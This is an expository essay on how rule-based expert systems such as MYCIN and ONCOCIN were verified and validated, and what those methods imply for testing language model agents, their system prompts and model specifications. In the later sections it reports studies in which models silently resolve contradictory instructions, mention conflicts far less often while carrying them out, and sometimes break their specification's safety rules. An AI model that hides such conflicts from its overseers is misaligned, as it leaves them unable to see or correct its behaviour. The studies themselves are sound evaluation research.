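# Validating expert systems: methods, results and lessons for evaluating language model agents

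## Expert systems, language model agents and what validation means

An expert system is a computer program that solves problems in a narrow field using knowledge its builders wrote down, usually as if-then rules. Universities and companies built many of them between the 1970s and the 1990s. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, mention systems that configured computers for the manufacturer Digital, advised on corporate tax, helped doctors plan chemotherapy and supported a bank's loan decisions. A mistake in any of these could cost money or hurt someone, so the builders needed ways to show that the advice deserved trust. Developers of language model agents, in which a language model takes actions as well as answering questions, now have the same need. How much the older methods can help them depends on how similar the two kinds of program are.

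### How a rule-based system reaches a conclusion

MYCIN, which a group at Stanford University began developing in the early 1970s, is among the best documented expert systems. It advised physicians on which organisms were probably causing a bacterial infection and which drugs to give. It had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

In *The Origin of Rule-Based Systems in AI*, Davis and King divide such a program into a set of rules, a database and an interpreter. The rules, together called the rule base, hold general knowledge of the field. The database holds the working facts about the current case. The interpreter, more often called the inference engine, is a general program that contains no medical knowledge. In its simplest form, it repeatedly finds a rule whose conditions match the working facts and carries out the rule's action, which changes those facts.

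Several rules may match at the same moment, and the engine then needs a policy for choosing. Davis and King list five:

- follow a fixed order of rules
- prefer the rule that matches the highest-priority fact
- prefer the most specific rule
- consult a separate network that ranks the rules
- prefer the rule that fired most recently, or the one that mentions the newest fact

The policy can matter as much as the rules. Davis and King describe simulations of human memory that behaved very differently although they differed only in the order of two rules. A person who reads such a rule base without knowing the policy therefore cannot predict what the program will do. MYCIN's designers mostly avoided this problem by having the engine run all the rules relevant to a question and pool the results, because a physician should consider every possibility.

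An engine can also work in either direction. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts and derives whatever follows. MYCIN mainly used backward chaining, which starts from a goal and looks for rules that could establish it. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* traces the start of a consultation, where the goal is to decide whether the patient has an organism that requires treatment. Under one rule, organisms associated with significant disease require treatment, so the engine looks for rules about significance. Under another, an organism is probably significant if it came from a normally sterile part of the body. No rule can determine where the sample came from, so the program prompts the physician for this information. But for laboratory results, the program prompts the physician first and uses its rules only if the physician does not have them.

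Medical rules are seldom certain, so each MYCIN rule carries a certainty factor, a number from −1 to +1 that the expert supplied. Each working fact carries one too. For a fact, +1 means it is known to be true, −1 means it is known to be false, and 0 means there is no evidence or the evidence balances out.

Shortliffe gives the following rule as an example. If the organism stains gram-negative, and it is rod-shaped, and it is aerobic (it grows in oxygen), then there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. Suppose the working facts for one organism are gram-negative at 1.0, rod-shaped at 0.8 and aerobic at 0.6. The engine takes the conditions in turn. Each must score above 0.2, a threshold that the Stanford group settled on by experience, and here all three do. The engine then treats the lowest score as its confidence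 in the whole premise, and multiplies it by the rule's own factor:

min(1.0, 0.8, 0.6) × 0.8 = 0.48

It records "Enterobacteriaceae, 0.48" among the working facts, where other rules can use it. If a different rule later supports the same conclusion, the engine combines the old strength X with the new strength Y:

Z = X + Y(1 − X)

A second rule of strength 0.5 raises the belief from 0.48 to 0.74. The result is the same whichever rule fires first, and it can never exceed 1. However, the formula treats every rule as new evidence. If someone entered the first rule twice under different names, both copies would fire and the belief would rise to 0.73 without any new information about the patient.

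Shortliffe presents certainty factors as an alternative to probabilities, though they look similar. Physicians who were unsure of an answer could attach a number between −10 and +10 to it, and the scale used whole numbers partly to discourage comparison with probabilities. Certainty factors are awkward to test because they don't predict frequencies. A tester cannot check a value of 0.48 by counting whether 48 in every 100 such organisms turn out to be Enterobacteriaceae.

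### Where the rules came from

Experts rarely wrote the rules alone. A knowledge engineer, a programmer who had learned enough of the field to ask sensible questions, interviewed the expert and turned the answers into rules. *Knowledge Engineering*, an account of how the Stanford group built MYCIN's rule base, reproduces a rule-entry session from 1974. The user typed a rule that if an organism was an anaerobic gram-negative rod, came from the blood and had probably entered through the gut, it was probably a bacteroides. When prompted for a certainty from 1 to 10, the user gave 9. The program converted the rule into its internal code, translated it back into English with gram-negative stain and rod shape as separate conditions, and displayed it for the user's approval.

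Most of the work was a cycle of revision. The expert proposed a change, the engineer made it and reran old cases to check that nothing had broken, and the two discussed any problems. The expert then tried new cases until one went wrong, and the cycle began again. It ended when a substantial number of new cases had passed. A rule base built this way reflects the cases somebody thought to try. *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988) quotes the software engineer David Parnas, who wrote that rules obtained by studying people "turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete, and inaccurate".

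The Stanford group had also hoped that experts could write each rule without looking at the others or knowing how the engine would use it. But some experts needed to see similar rules before they could decide on a certainty factor, and sometimes they had to understand how a new rule would affect the whole line of reasoning.

These programs would have been easier to test against a full specification, a document stating the right output for every input, but their tasks were hard to specify this fully. As *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* points out, few medical problems have a step-by-step procedure that is both practical and guaranteed to work, so physicians rely on judgement and rules of thumb. Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, attributes most of the special difficulty of testing expert systems to the difficulty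 of specifying their tasks. Practitioners relied on skill and made judgements that nobody had spelled out, and it was often impossible to determine even which information was relevant.

Some problems also had no single right answer. Experts make mistakes and disagree, so Lydiard recommended that testers look for adequacy and estimate how often the system errs and the consequences of each error. Testers still need a reference standard, an answer or judgement to score the output against. According to Rushby, this can be either the objectively correct answer or the answer human experts give when they have the same information as the program. In medicine, the correct answer may be discovered only at autopsy, so testers often have to use the experts' opinion.

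A partial specification may still be possible. Rushby separates desired competency, how well a system should perform, from minimum competency, how badly it may be allowed to perform. His examples include a program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. Nobody could easily define the best loading plan, let alone recognise it. But the aircraft has to stay balanced when crews drop heavy equipment by parachute, and a second program could check any plan for balance by calculating the centre of gravity at each stage of unloading. Where such a minimum exists, a tester can check whether a system meets it without deciding what an expert would have done.

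### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its written specification, and validation checks that it does what its users need. O'Keefe and O'Leary repeat the common shorthand that verification is building the system right and validation is building the right system. Lydiard complains that writers of the period used the two words, and "evaluation" as well, interchangeably. O'Keefe and O'Leary kept "evaluation" for the question of whether a system was worth having, whereas language model researchers now use it for almost any test.

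MYCIN's drug rules show why the distinction between verification and validation matters. For each organism, a rule listed candidate drugs with the probability that the organism would be sensitive to them. For the bacterium *Pseudomonas*, it gave 0.96 for gentamicin and 0.65 for carbenicillin. Those figures came from the microbiology laboratory at Stanford's hospital, and Shortliffe notes that they would need adjusting if resistance changed there or if another hospital wanted the program. Suppose a second hospital, where *Pseudomonas* has become resistant to gentamicin, installs the rules unchanged. The rule base still passes verification because no two rules contradict each other, no chain of rules runs in a circle, and every number matches its source document. But it recommends a drug that will probably fail. No check limited to the rules and their specification can reveal this error, because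 it is a mismatch between the rules and the hospital's patients.

The rules could become wrong over time even at Stanford's own hospital, just as they could be wrong at a distant one, because antibiotic resistance could change while the rules stayed the same. O'Keefe and O'Leary make the general point that an expert system is both software and a model of human knowledge, and the model can be wrong even when the software has no faults.

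### Language model agents

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Further training then rewards useful answers. *Survey on Evaluation of LLM-based Agents* (Yehudai, Eden and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model inside a multi-step process, with external tools and a shared state that carries information from one model call to the next. The scaffold is the software around the model, which holds the instructions, tools, memory and control loop.

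Suppose a hospital gave MYCIN's task to an agent. The scaffold would send the model its instructions, the patient's notes and a list of tools. If the model requested the culture results, the scaffold would run the query, add the results to the text and call the model again. This would continue until the model made a recommendation or, if its tools allowed, placed the order itself. The accumulated text corresponds to MYCIN's working facts, and the loop slightly resembles an inference engine's, but the model's weights, not the loop, largely determine the next step. The weights also hold most of the medical knowledge, so the separation between knowledge and engine that MYCIN's designers worked for is mostly gone.

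The difference with the widest consequences is that a language model's weights contain no list of rules that people can read. When MYCIN reached a bad conclusion, its developers could print the rules behind it in English, find the faulty one and change it. Researchers can recover some of the structure inside a language model, but nobody can read through its medical knowledge line by line, and retraining to correct one answer may alter others. The scaffold is a partial exception, because people write its instructions and its limits on tool use, and others can inspect them.

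MYCIN gave the same advice whenever the physician gave the same answers. A language model agent may not, because the model usually picks each piece of text at random from a range of likely continuations. Two runs on the same patient can diverge early and end in different actions, so a single run on a test case is one sample of the agent's behavior.

Language model agents also accept a far wider range of inputs than expert systems did. MYCIN in 1975 used 65 clinical parameters, most of them with a defined range of values. If it could not match a reply even after correcting the spelling, it displayed some acceptable answers and repeated the question. Its testers could not have tried every combination of answers either, since even 65 yes-or-no questions allow about 37 billion billion, but they could list the questions. Testers of an agent have no such list, because it accepts any text, including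 whatever its tools fetch from files and web pages.

MYCIN gave advice, and a physician decided whether to act on it. An agent with the right tools can send messages, delete files or spend money, so a careless test can do real harm. Testers have to examine the agent's actions as well as its final report.

Lastly, the developer of an agent often does not control the model. Many expert system developers similarly bought a shell, a ready-made inference engine, and added their own rules. O'Keefe and O'Leary warned them against assuming that the engine worked as expected, particularly in a new version. Those developers still controlled their rules, however. When a supplier replaces a language model, both the knowledge and the engine change, so earlier test results no longer describe the system in use.

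The people who built and studied expert systems left several kinds of evidence about how to test them. They searched rule bases for logical faults, ran test cases, and planted errors to see which checking methods would find them. They asked panels of experts to judge a program's advice without knowing its source, as with MYCIN, and scored programs on cases with known answers. Some studied systems during acceptance tests and daily use, others surveyed developers about what they did in practice, and safety engineers set out the requirements a system must meet before lives depend on it.

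## Checking the rules without running the system

The rules of an expert system are text, so a program can search them for mistakes before anyone runs a case. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe argue for doing this in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* because a new system often cannot run even simple cases until its builders have written much of the rule base, and because hundreds of test runs rarely guarantee that the rules are free of errors. Checking programs look for anomalies, which are patterns in the rules that suggest an error.

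### What counts as an anomaly

Each tool had its own names for the anomalies until *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems* (Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh, 1992) set out common definitions. The examples below come from that paper and from *Building Validation Tools For Knowledge-Based Systems* (Stachowitz, Chang and colleagues), which describes work at the aerospace company Lockheed.

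| Anomaly | Two rules that show it | Why it is suspicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Redundancy | If X is male and a parent, X is a father. If X is a parent and male, X is a father. | The rules are duplicates. |
| Subsumption | If X is tenured and not on the staff, X is a university member. If X is tenured, X is a university member. | Whenever the narrower rule fires, the broader one fires too. |
| Conflict | If X is big, X is expensive. If X is big, X is not expensive. | One fact leads to opposite conclusions. |
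| Circularity | If X has a degree, X is a graduate. If X is a graduate, X has a degree. | The engine could go round forever. |
| Unreachable conclusion | If X teaches and is tenured, X is a "profesor". If X is a professor, X has a doctorate. | Because of the misspelling, no other rule uses the first conclusion. |
| Missing rule | If the item is small, the cost is low. If the item is large, the cost is high. | No rule covers medium items. |

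An anomaly in the rules is not necessarily an error. According to Suwa and colleagues, conflict is the only kind of inconsistency that is certain to be one. Redundant rules do no harm in an engine that stops at the first rule to succeed, at least until someone edits one copy and not the other. In MYCIN, however, they inflated the certainty of the conclusion. Some builders wrote subsumed rules on purpose, using the broad rule as a default for cases that the narrow one missed. Many missing rules are unnecessary because they would cover impossible cases, such as pregnant men. The checking programs therefore listed the anomalies and left a person to decide which were errors.

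### From TEIRESIAS to CHECK

According to Rushby, the first attempt to automate this debugging was TEIRESIAS, which worked on MYCIN's rules. The program recorded which facts usually appeared in rules that reached a given kind of conclusion. If an expert added a rule without one of the usual facts, such as the patient's age, TEIRESIAS prompted the expert to consider including it. Because it checked new rules against patterns in existing ones, it needed a nearly complete rule base and would not have flagged a new rule that repeated an old mistake.

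Suwa and colleagues wrote a more systematic checker for ONCOCIN, a program that advised physicians at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients receiving experimental treatments. Each ONCOCIN rule set one value, such as a dose, in a stated context, such as one drug within one combination of drugs. The checker grouped the rules that set the same value in the same context. For each group, it listed every fact used in the rules' conditions, made a table with a row for each combination of those facts' values, and marked which rules applied in each row.

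One table covered the dose of the drug Cytoxan in the CVP combination. The rules depended on three facts: whether the patient's blood counts required a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. With two possibilities for each, the table had eight rows. One row had two redundant rules that gave the same dose, and another had two conflicting rules that gave different doses. Two rows had no rule, so the program drafted the missing rules and left the dose blank for the oncologist to fill in.

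Another row had two rules with different doses, but the checker correctly passed it because one rule was a default, which ONCOCIN's engine tried only after the ordinary rules had failed. So the checker had to account for how the engine chose between rules, even though it examined only their text.

The checker ran while the team was still building ONCOCIN, and it found rules the oncologist had overlooked. Most of the conflicts and redundancies came from rules with the wrong context. Suwa and colleagues did not publish counts, but report that both engineers and oncologists found the tables much easier to read than the separate rules.

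The method's weakness is the size of its tables. If a group of rules depends on k facts with v possible values each, its table needs v^k rows. Preece and colleagues describe a system of only 144 rules, with 49 facts of three values each, whose full table would need 3^49 rows, or about 2.4 × 10^23. ONCOCIN avoided this because its contexts split the rules into small groups. Other systems could not rely on such a split. In two rule bases that Preece's group had, more than 90 percent of the rules set the same value.

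*Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985), by Nguyen and colleagues at Lockheed, presented CHECK, a program that avoided the large tables by comparing rules in pairs. CHECK recorded how the conditions of each pair were related, how their conclusions were related, and which conclusions supplied the conditions of other rules. Two rules with the same conditions and opposite conclusions were in conflict. The links from conclusions to conditions formed a graph. A loop in the graph meant the rules were circular, and a conclusion with no onward link was unreachable unless the builders had declared it a goal. A base of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 500 rules give 124,750 pairs, which is manageable.

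### Contradictions that no pair of rules reveals

Rushby shows what this approach misses with a set of five rules:

1. If P or Q, then A.
2. If Q or R, then B.
3. If A and B, then T.
4. If A, then D.
5. If B, then not D.

Suppose a user enters Q. Rule 1 yields A and rule 2 yields B. Rule 4 then yields D, while rule 5 yields not-D. A checker that compares rules in pairs misses this contradiction because it arises from a chain of four rules. Rules 4 and 5 have opposite conclusions, but their conditions are different and neither includes the other, so the checker does not flag them.

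The repair, which Rushby takes from the researchers Bellman and Walter, is to trace each of the incompatible conclusions back to the inputs. D follows from "P or Q", and not-D follows from "Q or R". The checker then joins the two conditions and tests whether they can hold together:

(P or Q) and (Q or R)

The rules derive both D and not-D exactly when the inputs make this formula true. Q alone makes it true, and so do P and R together, so the rule base is inconsistent.

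The same technique finds gaps. The checker joins the conditions for every possible value of a conclusion with "or", and the result should be true for all inputs. Rushby tried this on an example from Bellman and Walter, in which a variable could be high, medium or false depending on a yes-or-no fact and a whole number. When the fact was false, the rules covered numbers above 20, numbers above 6 and up to 20, and numbers below 6, but not 6 itself. A theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, failed to show that the rules covered every case. With "below 6" changed to "6 or below", it found a proof in a couple of seconds.

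Ginsberg (1988), in *Knowledge-Base Reduction*, applied the idea to whole rule bases with a program named KB-Reducer. It starts with the rules that depend only on inputs and moves up to rules that depend on other rules. For each conclusion, it builds a label listing the smallest sets of inputs that produce it. In Rushby's example, the label for A is {P} or {Q}, and the label for B is {Q} or {R}. D inherits A's label, and not-D inherits B's. {Q} is in both labels, so Q alone produces a contradiction. P and R might also occur together, so KB-Reducer would report a potential contradiction unless the user had declared that combination impossible.

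Such thorough checking takes a lot of computing. A set of inputs can require each input to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, so n inputs allow up to 3^n sets, or about 850 billion for 25 inputs. Ginsberg accepts that any method guaranteed to find every contradiction must become unworkable in the worst case. Real rule bases were far from the worst case, because people do not write rules for every combination. KB-Reducer needed 35,000 sets and ten hours of computing for a base of 570 rules. Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that Boeing later ran a successor on seven of its systems. None reached the worst case, but the tool still needed a great deal of computing.

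The Lockheed group's next program, EVA, was designed to find contradictions that depend on what terms mean. A checker that only compares symbols treats "male" and "pregnant" as unrelated, so it finds no error in a rule base that concludes both about one patient. EVA let developers declare which facts were incompatible, then tried to prove that the rules could produce them together. It could also prompt developers for such declarations. Stachowitz and colleagues give the example of two rules, one concluding that new, big things are expensive and the other that broken, big things are not. These rules conflict only for something new, big and broken. EVA would ask the developer whether such a thing could exist and, if the answer was no, store that as a constraint for later checks.

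EVA's designers wanted it to work on any expert system in any language. *Testing validation tools on CLIPS-based expert systems* describes a trial on a NASA program that diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a jet backpack for astronauts. But EVA's translators captured only the parts of a system that stated facts and implications, and missed those that prescribed a sequence of steps. By the time of Preece's review, nobody inside or outside Lockheed was using EVA.

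Preece's own tool, COVER, sorted the checks by running time. Checks for misspelt or unused items take time proportional to the number of rules, comparisons of pairs take time proportional to the square of that number, and the time for checks of whole chains grows exponentially. A developer could run the faster checks after adding a few rules and save the chain checks for major revisions. Running the faster checks first also made the results easier to understand, because a single duplicated rule produces an anomaly in every chain that passes through it.

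COVER also made the search for missing rules practical. It tried only combinations of facts that existing rules already connected, starting with the smallest. If no rule covered a small combination, COVER did not need to try larger ones that contained it. For the system with 49 facts, it generated about 11,000 combinations instead of 2.4 × 10^23. However, COVER might never try two facts together if no rule connected them, and knowledge is likely to be missing where the builders never thought of a connection.

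These methods found real faults in working systems. Even a pen-and-paper analysis of a 327-rule program for managing road maintenance exposed errors that the program's developers and users had not known about, according to the foreword to the Federal Highway Administration's *Verification, Validation and Evaluation of Expert Systems* (1995).

### A consistent rule base can still be false

As Preece notes, anomaly checkers inspect only the form of the rules and contain no knowledge of the real world. MYCIN's drug figures could pass every logical check and still be wrong for another hospital. If somebody had mistyped 75 percent as 57 in the ONCOCIN rule that set a dose relative to the previous one, no other rule would have contradicted it. Somebody who knows the subject has to judge whether the rules are true. Culbert, Riley and Savely (1987), in *Approaches to the verification of rule-based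 expert systems*, suggested that NASA use the panels of flight specialists it had set up for earlier programmes to do this.

Rushby suspected that the anomalies were also a sign of a deeper problem. He cites a comparison of two systems that diagnosed electrical faults in a satellite. Engineers wrote the first system's 110 rules by hand. A checking program flagged seven problems in them, and the system correctly diagnosed 10 of 14 simulated failures. A computer generated the second system's 75 rules from a model of the satellite's electrical system. These rules had no flagged problems, and the system diagnosed all 14 failures. Rushby concluded that checkers treat the symptoms of unreliable rules but not the cause. Fourteen failures is a small test, and he does not say whether the seven problems caused the four wrong diagnoses. Still, the comparison supports his advice to check the source of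 the rules where there is one.

He also complained that none of the tools he reviewed had a formal definition of consistency. In logic, a set of statements is consistent if at least one situation makes them all true. Suppose one rule concludes q, another concludes not-q, and both apply if p and r are true. The rules are consistent in the logical sense because both hold whenever p is false. An expert system needs a stronger guarantee that no possible input leads to a clash. Whether a clash occurs also depends on the engine, as the default rule in ONCOCIN shows. Preece and colleagues later supplied formal definitions, but only for rule bases without certainty factors, which would have excluded MYCIN.

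### Contradictions in an agent's written instructions

A language model's weights contain no rules for these programs to check, but people write much of what governs an agent. The scaffold sends the model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, with every request. A company may add policies about what the agent is allowed to do. The model's developer may also have trained it to follow a model specification, a document that describes how the model should behave. *Agents as Software* (2026) proposes that developers analyse prompts, policies and tool descriptions before an agent runs, much as they analyse conventional code.

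The old methods transfer most directly to the scaffold, because it is code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a search for paths in the scaffold that could repeat a costly action without an effective limit. This modern form of the circularity check must similarly distinguish harmless loops from endless ones.

System prompts are harder to check because they are written in ordinary English. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examines the 1,490-line prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It divides the prompt into 56 blocks and labels each by subject and by whether it commands, forbids, advises or informs. It then applies five rules to pairs of blocks. Checking every pair against every rule would take about 15,680 comparisons, but skipping pairs with nothing in common reduces this to between 100 and 200.

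Mason identified 21 problems. Thirteen were restatements of one constraint in slightly different words, which could become inconsistent if somebody edited only one of them. Two were unclear priorities and two were hidden dependencies. The remaining four were direct contradictions about a to-do list tool, which the general instructions required the agent always to use but the instructions for saving and submitting code forbade.

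By Mason's count, a simple program could have found 20 of the 21 without a language model, but only by using labels that a person had supplied. The exception resembles Rushby's five rules because it arose from instructions in separate parts of the prompt, none of which was faulty alone. A planning mode restricted the file-editing tools, and a general policy prohibited using the command line instead. Mason also had several language models read the prompts of three coding agents and note anything interesting, which produced 152 findings. Nobody recorded a human verdict on each finding, so that figure is not a count of faults.

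Even the four contradictions are open to interpretation. A person might read the ban as an exception to the general instruction, just as some inference engines prefer the most specific rule. The developer of an expert system could find out which policy the engine followed, but a prompt's author cannot look this up for a language model. Mason points out that the model resolves the contradiction without raising an error or a warning.

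Model specifications are vaguer still, and the largest study of them searched for troublesome situations instead of comparing sentences. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that forced a trade-off between the two values. In one request, a user wanted a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud would definitely save 50 percent. Twelve models from four companies answered the requests, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The answers diverged widely in over 70,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios.

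The researchers expected models to disagree most where a specification was unclear, because unclear guidance gives inconsistent signals in training. To test this, they had three language models judge, by majority vote, whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification. One of the judges, OpenAI's o3, was also one of the five models tested. All five models failed to comply in 1.1 percent of 1,000 randomly sampled scenarios, and in 5.1 percent of 1,000 scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. Some of these failures came from direct contradictions in the specification. For example, when a request could serve either legitimate research or harm, a model broke the safety restrictions if it answered and the instruction to assume best intentions if it refused.

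Zhang and colleagues also found gaps in the specification. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model declined to explain how to make a firearm, but only some offered other safety advice. The judges passed all the answers because the specification had too little detail to separate the better ones from the worse.

The study resembles the test on Rushby's five rules, since both look for situations where two incompatible requirements apply. But KB-Reducer could work through every combination of inputs, while a sample of requests can reveal contradictions but can't show that none are left. A failure by all five models also doesn't prove that the document is at fault, because models from one developer may share a flaw in training. Another weakness is that the judges often disagreed. Any two of them agreed on only 68 to 77 percent of answers, and their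 overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to ambiguity in the specification. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum that left out evolution, and a model wrote it. One judge passed the curriculum because it contained nothing false, and another failed it because of the omission.

### Translating policies into logic

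A developer could use the old tools again by turning a written policy into formal rules. In *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a language model translates the policy and a conventional logic program makes the decisions. The program applies the rules exactly, but the translation may leave out parts of the policy, and it had known gaps in some of the areas tested.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) requires that every relevant part of the policy appear in the translated rules and that every rule have a basis in the policy. Finally, developers compare the rules' decisions with those of a language model that has read the original policy. When they differ, developers either revise the rules or show that the model was wrong. This tests whether the rules match one model's reading of the policy. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that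 a direct check is impossible because natural language is ambiguous, so the policy has no single meaning to compare the rules with. For a short policy, having a person approve the rules, as in MYCIN's rule-entry program, still seems the better check because the person is independent of the model that translated the policy.

The clearest contradictions are the least typical of a model specification. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) builds a benchmark from pairs such as "Respond in English" and "Respond in French", and excludes instructions too vague to have a clear opposite. That rule might well exclude an instruction more typical of a specification, such as "Assume best intentions".

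### When the reader is a learned model

Language models can help to find contradictions because they can interpret instructions that have no formal version. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 100 writing tasks. Adding one contradictory requirement at a time, such as a minimum of ten sentences for an email that had to contain exactly five, produced 864 flawed instructions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 87.3 percent at detecting whether an instruction contained a conflict, on a measure that penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms. Most of the stronger models did worse when the two requirements were of different kinds, such as a required phrase and a required style.

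The models reported conflicts less often when they had to carry out the instructions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the best model tested, mentioned the conflict in only 45 percent of cases. GPT-4o wrote the text without comment in 97.5 percent of cases with one or two conflicts. Newer models have replaced both, and writing an email is simpler than acting as an agent, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents. The lower rate of reporting while carrying out instructions is still a reason to check them separately, before an agent acts on them.

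Gaps are also harder to notice in language model agents. When no MYCIN rule applied, the program reached no conclusion, so its developers could see that something was missing. A language model usually produces an answer anyway, based on what it learned in training. The answer may be sensible, but its fluency makes it hard to see that nobody decided what the agent should do in that case.

A check that finds no errors also proves less for a language model agent than it did for an expert system. An inference engine carried out its rules exactly, so anyone who knew how the engine worked could use a proof about the rules to prove how the program would behave. An instruction to a language model may have too little effect on its output, or none. A prompt without contradictions removes one cause of bad behaviour, but only tests of the running agent can show whether it follows the prompt.

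Contradictions in a model specification may already have affected the agent before anyone runs it. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that when principles conflict, the people who rate answers and the training algorithms have to resolve the conflict. Training builds those resolutions into the weights. If a developer later corrects the specification, the model doesn't change until someone retrains it.

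## Running test cases: coverage, variation and repetition

Developers who had checked their rules still had to run the system on test cases to see how it behaved. They could try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the value of testing depended heavily on which cases they chose and what they learned from each one.

### Choosing the cases

Rushby adapted three testing methods from conventional software. In functional testing, the tester uses the requirements to group inputs that the program should treat alike, then tries some from each group and some at its boundaries. For a program that processes words, these might be inputs with no words, one word, several words and a huge number of words. In structural testing, the tester studies the program and picks inputs that exercise all its parts. In random testing, the tester draws inputs at the rates expected in daily use, which tends to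 reveal the most troublesome faults first.

For conventional software, the evidence Rushby reviewed favored random testing, then functional testing, then path testing, a thorough kind of structural testing. He recommended using all three because they complement each other. Random cases can also cover a program's structure well. In one experiment he cites, random test sets averaging 13 inputs exercised 93 percent of the branches in ten programs, which had 12 to 102 branches each. About three well-chosen inputs per program would have covered just as much. Small test sets are valuable for expert systems because a specialist often has to judge every answer.

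Structural testing needed the most adaptation. The text of a conventional program fixes the order of its steps, so a tester can count the statements executed, the decisions taken both ways or the paths followed. A rule base has no such order, so Rushby proposed counting rules instead. At a minimum, every rule should fire during testing. A stricter standard is that every rule should also fail to fire in some test.

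For MYCIN's rule about the Enterobacteriaceae, one case with a gram-negative, rod-shaped, aerobic organism makes the rule fire and so meets the minimum standard. The stricter standard also requires a case in which the rule does not fire, such as one with a gram-positive organism. Neither standard requires testing combinations of rules, which Rushby left to future research. If 20 rules can each fire or not, there are about a million combinations.

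Full coverage would not prove the rules right, because a faulty rule may give a wrong result in only some of the cases where it fires, and the tests can miss those cases. Rushby explains that designing a set of tests that only a correct program could pass is as hard as proving the program correct.

Testers also could not easily predict which rules a case would exercise, because that depended on the inference engine's policy for choosing between matching rules. Rushby wanted engines to have a test mode that explored every possible sequence of rules. The engines then on sale had no such mode, but some offered a choice of policies, so a tester could repeat every case under each policy. If the answer changed, somebody had to decide whether both answers were acceptable.

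Developers ran few formal tests. Rushby counted 10 cases in the evaluation of MYCIN and 50 in the evaluation of R1, which configured computers for Digital. He thought such tests showed that a system could perform like an expert but revealed little about how often it performed badly. To find bad performance, he suggested running many more cases and scanning the output for implausible answers, which takes much less work than having experts grade every answer.

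### Testing the backpack program

In *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, Rushby and Crow (1990) tried these methods on NASA's prototype for diagnosing faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, the astronaut's jet backpack. The backpack had 24 thrusters and two control units, A and B, which normally shared the work. If one unit failed, the astronaut could switch to a backup mode in which the other controlled all the working thrusters. Astronauts had to diagnose such faults by hand. The prototype's developers wanted to automate this and started with a simplified model of the backpack.

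Seventy-three of the prototype's 104 rules recorded which thrusters should fire in response to each command. If the signals sent to the thrusters did not match these rules, the program marked one unit as suspect and tested the units separately in backup mode.

Rushby and Crow sorted the possible inputs into eleven classes, using both the program's documentation and the routes through its rules. They generated thousands of cases by script, tested seven classes exhaustively and tried a few cases from each of the others. The program failed in four classes:

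- With no command, it went into an endless loop.
- With several commands at once, it reported that the backpack was working normally without testing anything.
- In two classes where the suspect unit worked in backup mode, it reported a "coupled" failure before it had tested the other unit. It then tested that unit and recovered correctly.

The failure with several commands was dangerous because the program could miss a real fault. The documentation stated that only one command would arrive at a time, but no rule checked this, and a malfunction could itself produce a supposedly impossible combination of commands. Rule coverage would not have exposed the problem, because the program had no rules for several commands at once and a tester could have made every existing rule fire without trying such a case. Functional testing found it because the classes were based partly on the kinds of input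 that could occur.

The most surprising fault was that the program depended on the order of its rules. Rushby and Crow had studied the code exhaustively and still could not explain why it worked. When the program flagged unit A as suspect, test rules that checked the unit and a recovery rule that declared it sound could match at the same time. The test rules fired first only because they came earlier in the file and the engine, CLIPS, happened to fire earlier rules first in a tie, which its documentation warned users not to rely on. When Rushby and Crow put the recovery rules ahead of the test rules, the program flagged a faulty unit A as suspect, then declared it sound without testing it. They recommended a test mode for CLIPS that would put tied rules in random order.

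They also tried path testing on the recovery rules for one unit. They drew a graph that linked one rule to another if the first could supply a condition of the second and their conditions did not contradict each other. The graph had twelve paths, but the program could follow only four of them. Two of the impossible paths arose because the developers had used separate markers for "unit A is good" and "unit A has failed" when one would have been enough. The other six arose because the graph left out facts about the program, such as that only one unit could be suspect at a time. A tester could therefore have covered at most 33 percent of the paths, so a path coverage figure means little until someone removes the impossible ones.

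To check their understanding, Rushby and Crow rewrote the program in BASIC, a simple conventional language. Their version omitted seven rules about fuel tanks and thrusters and took about 100 lines, while the corresponding 97 rules in the original took 1,467. Experiments with it also helped them see how poorly the original handled multiple inputs.

Rushby and Crow concluded that the prototype was "not AI software in any meaningful sense". It followed a fixed procedure and looked up the correct signals in what was essentially a table, without the searching by rules of thumb that they considered typical of expert systems. It was also a demonstration program that nobody had tested exhaustively. Its error count is therefore weak evidence about programs such as MYCIN. The problem with rule order is more general, because any developer can come to rely on engine behavior that the supplier never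 guaranteed. The prototype's developers had apparently learned of this behavior by watching CLIPS run, and nothing they saw contradicted it.

### Varying a case and rerunning old ones

Once an expert had judged a test case, the tester could learn more from it by changing it slightly. Rushby recommended this sensitivity analysis because people worried that expert systems were fragile, and a large change in output after a small change in input would be a warning. The method assumes that similar cases should have similar answers. This can be wrong in medicine, where nearly identical symptoms sometimes call for different diagnoses.

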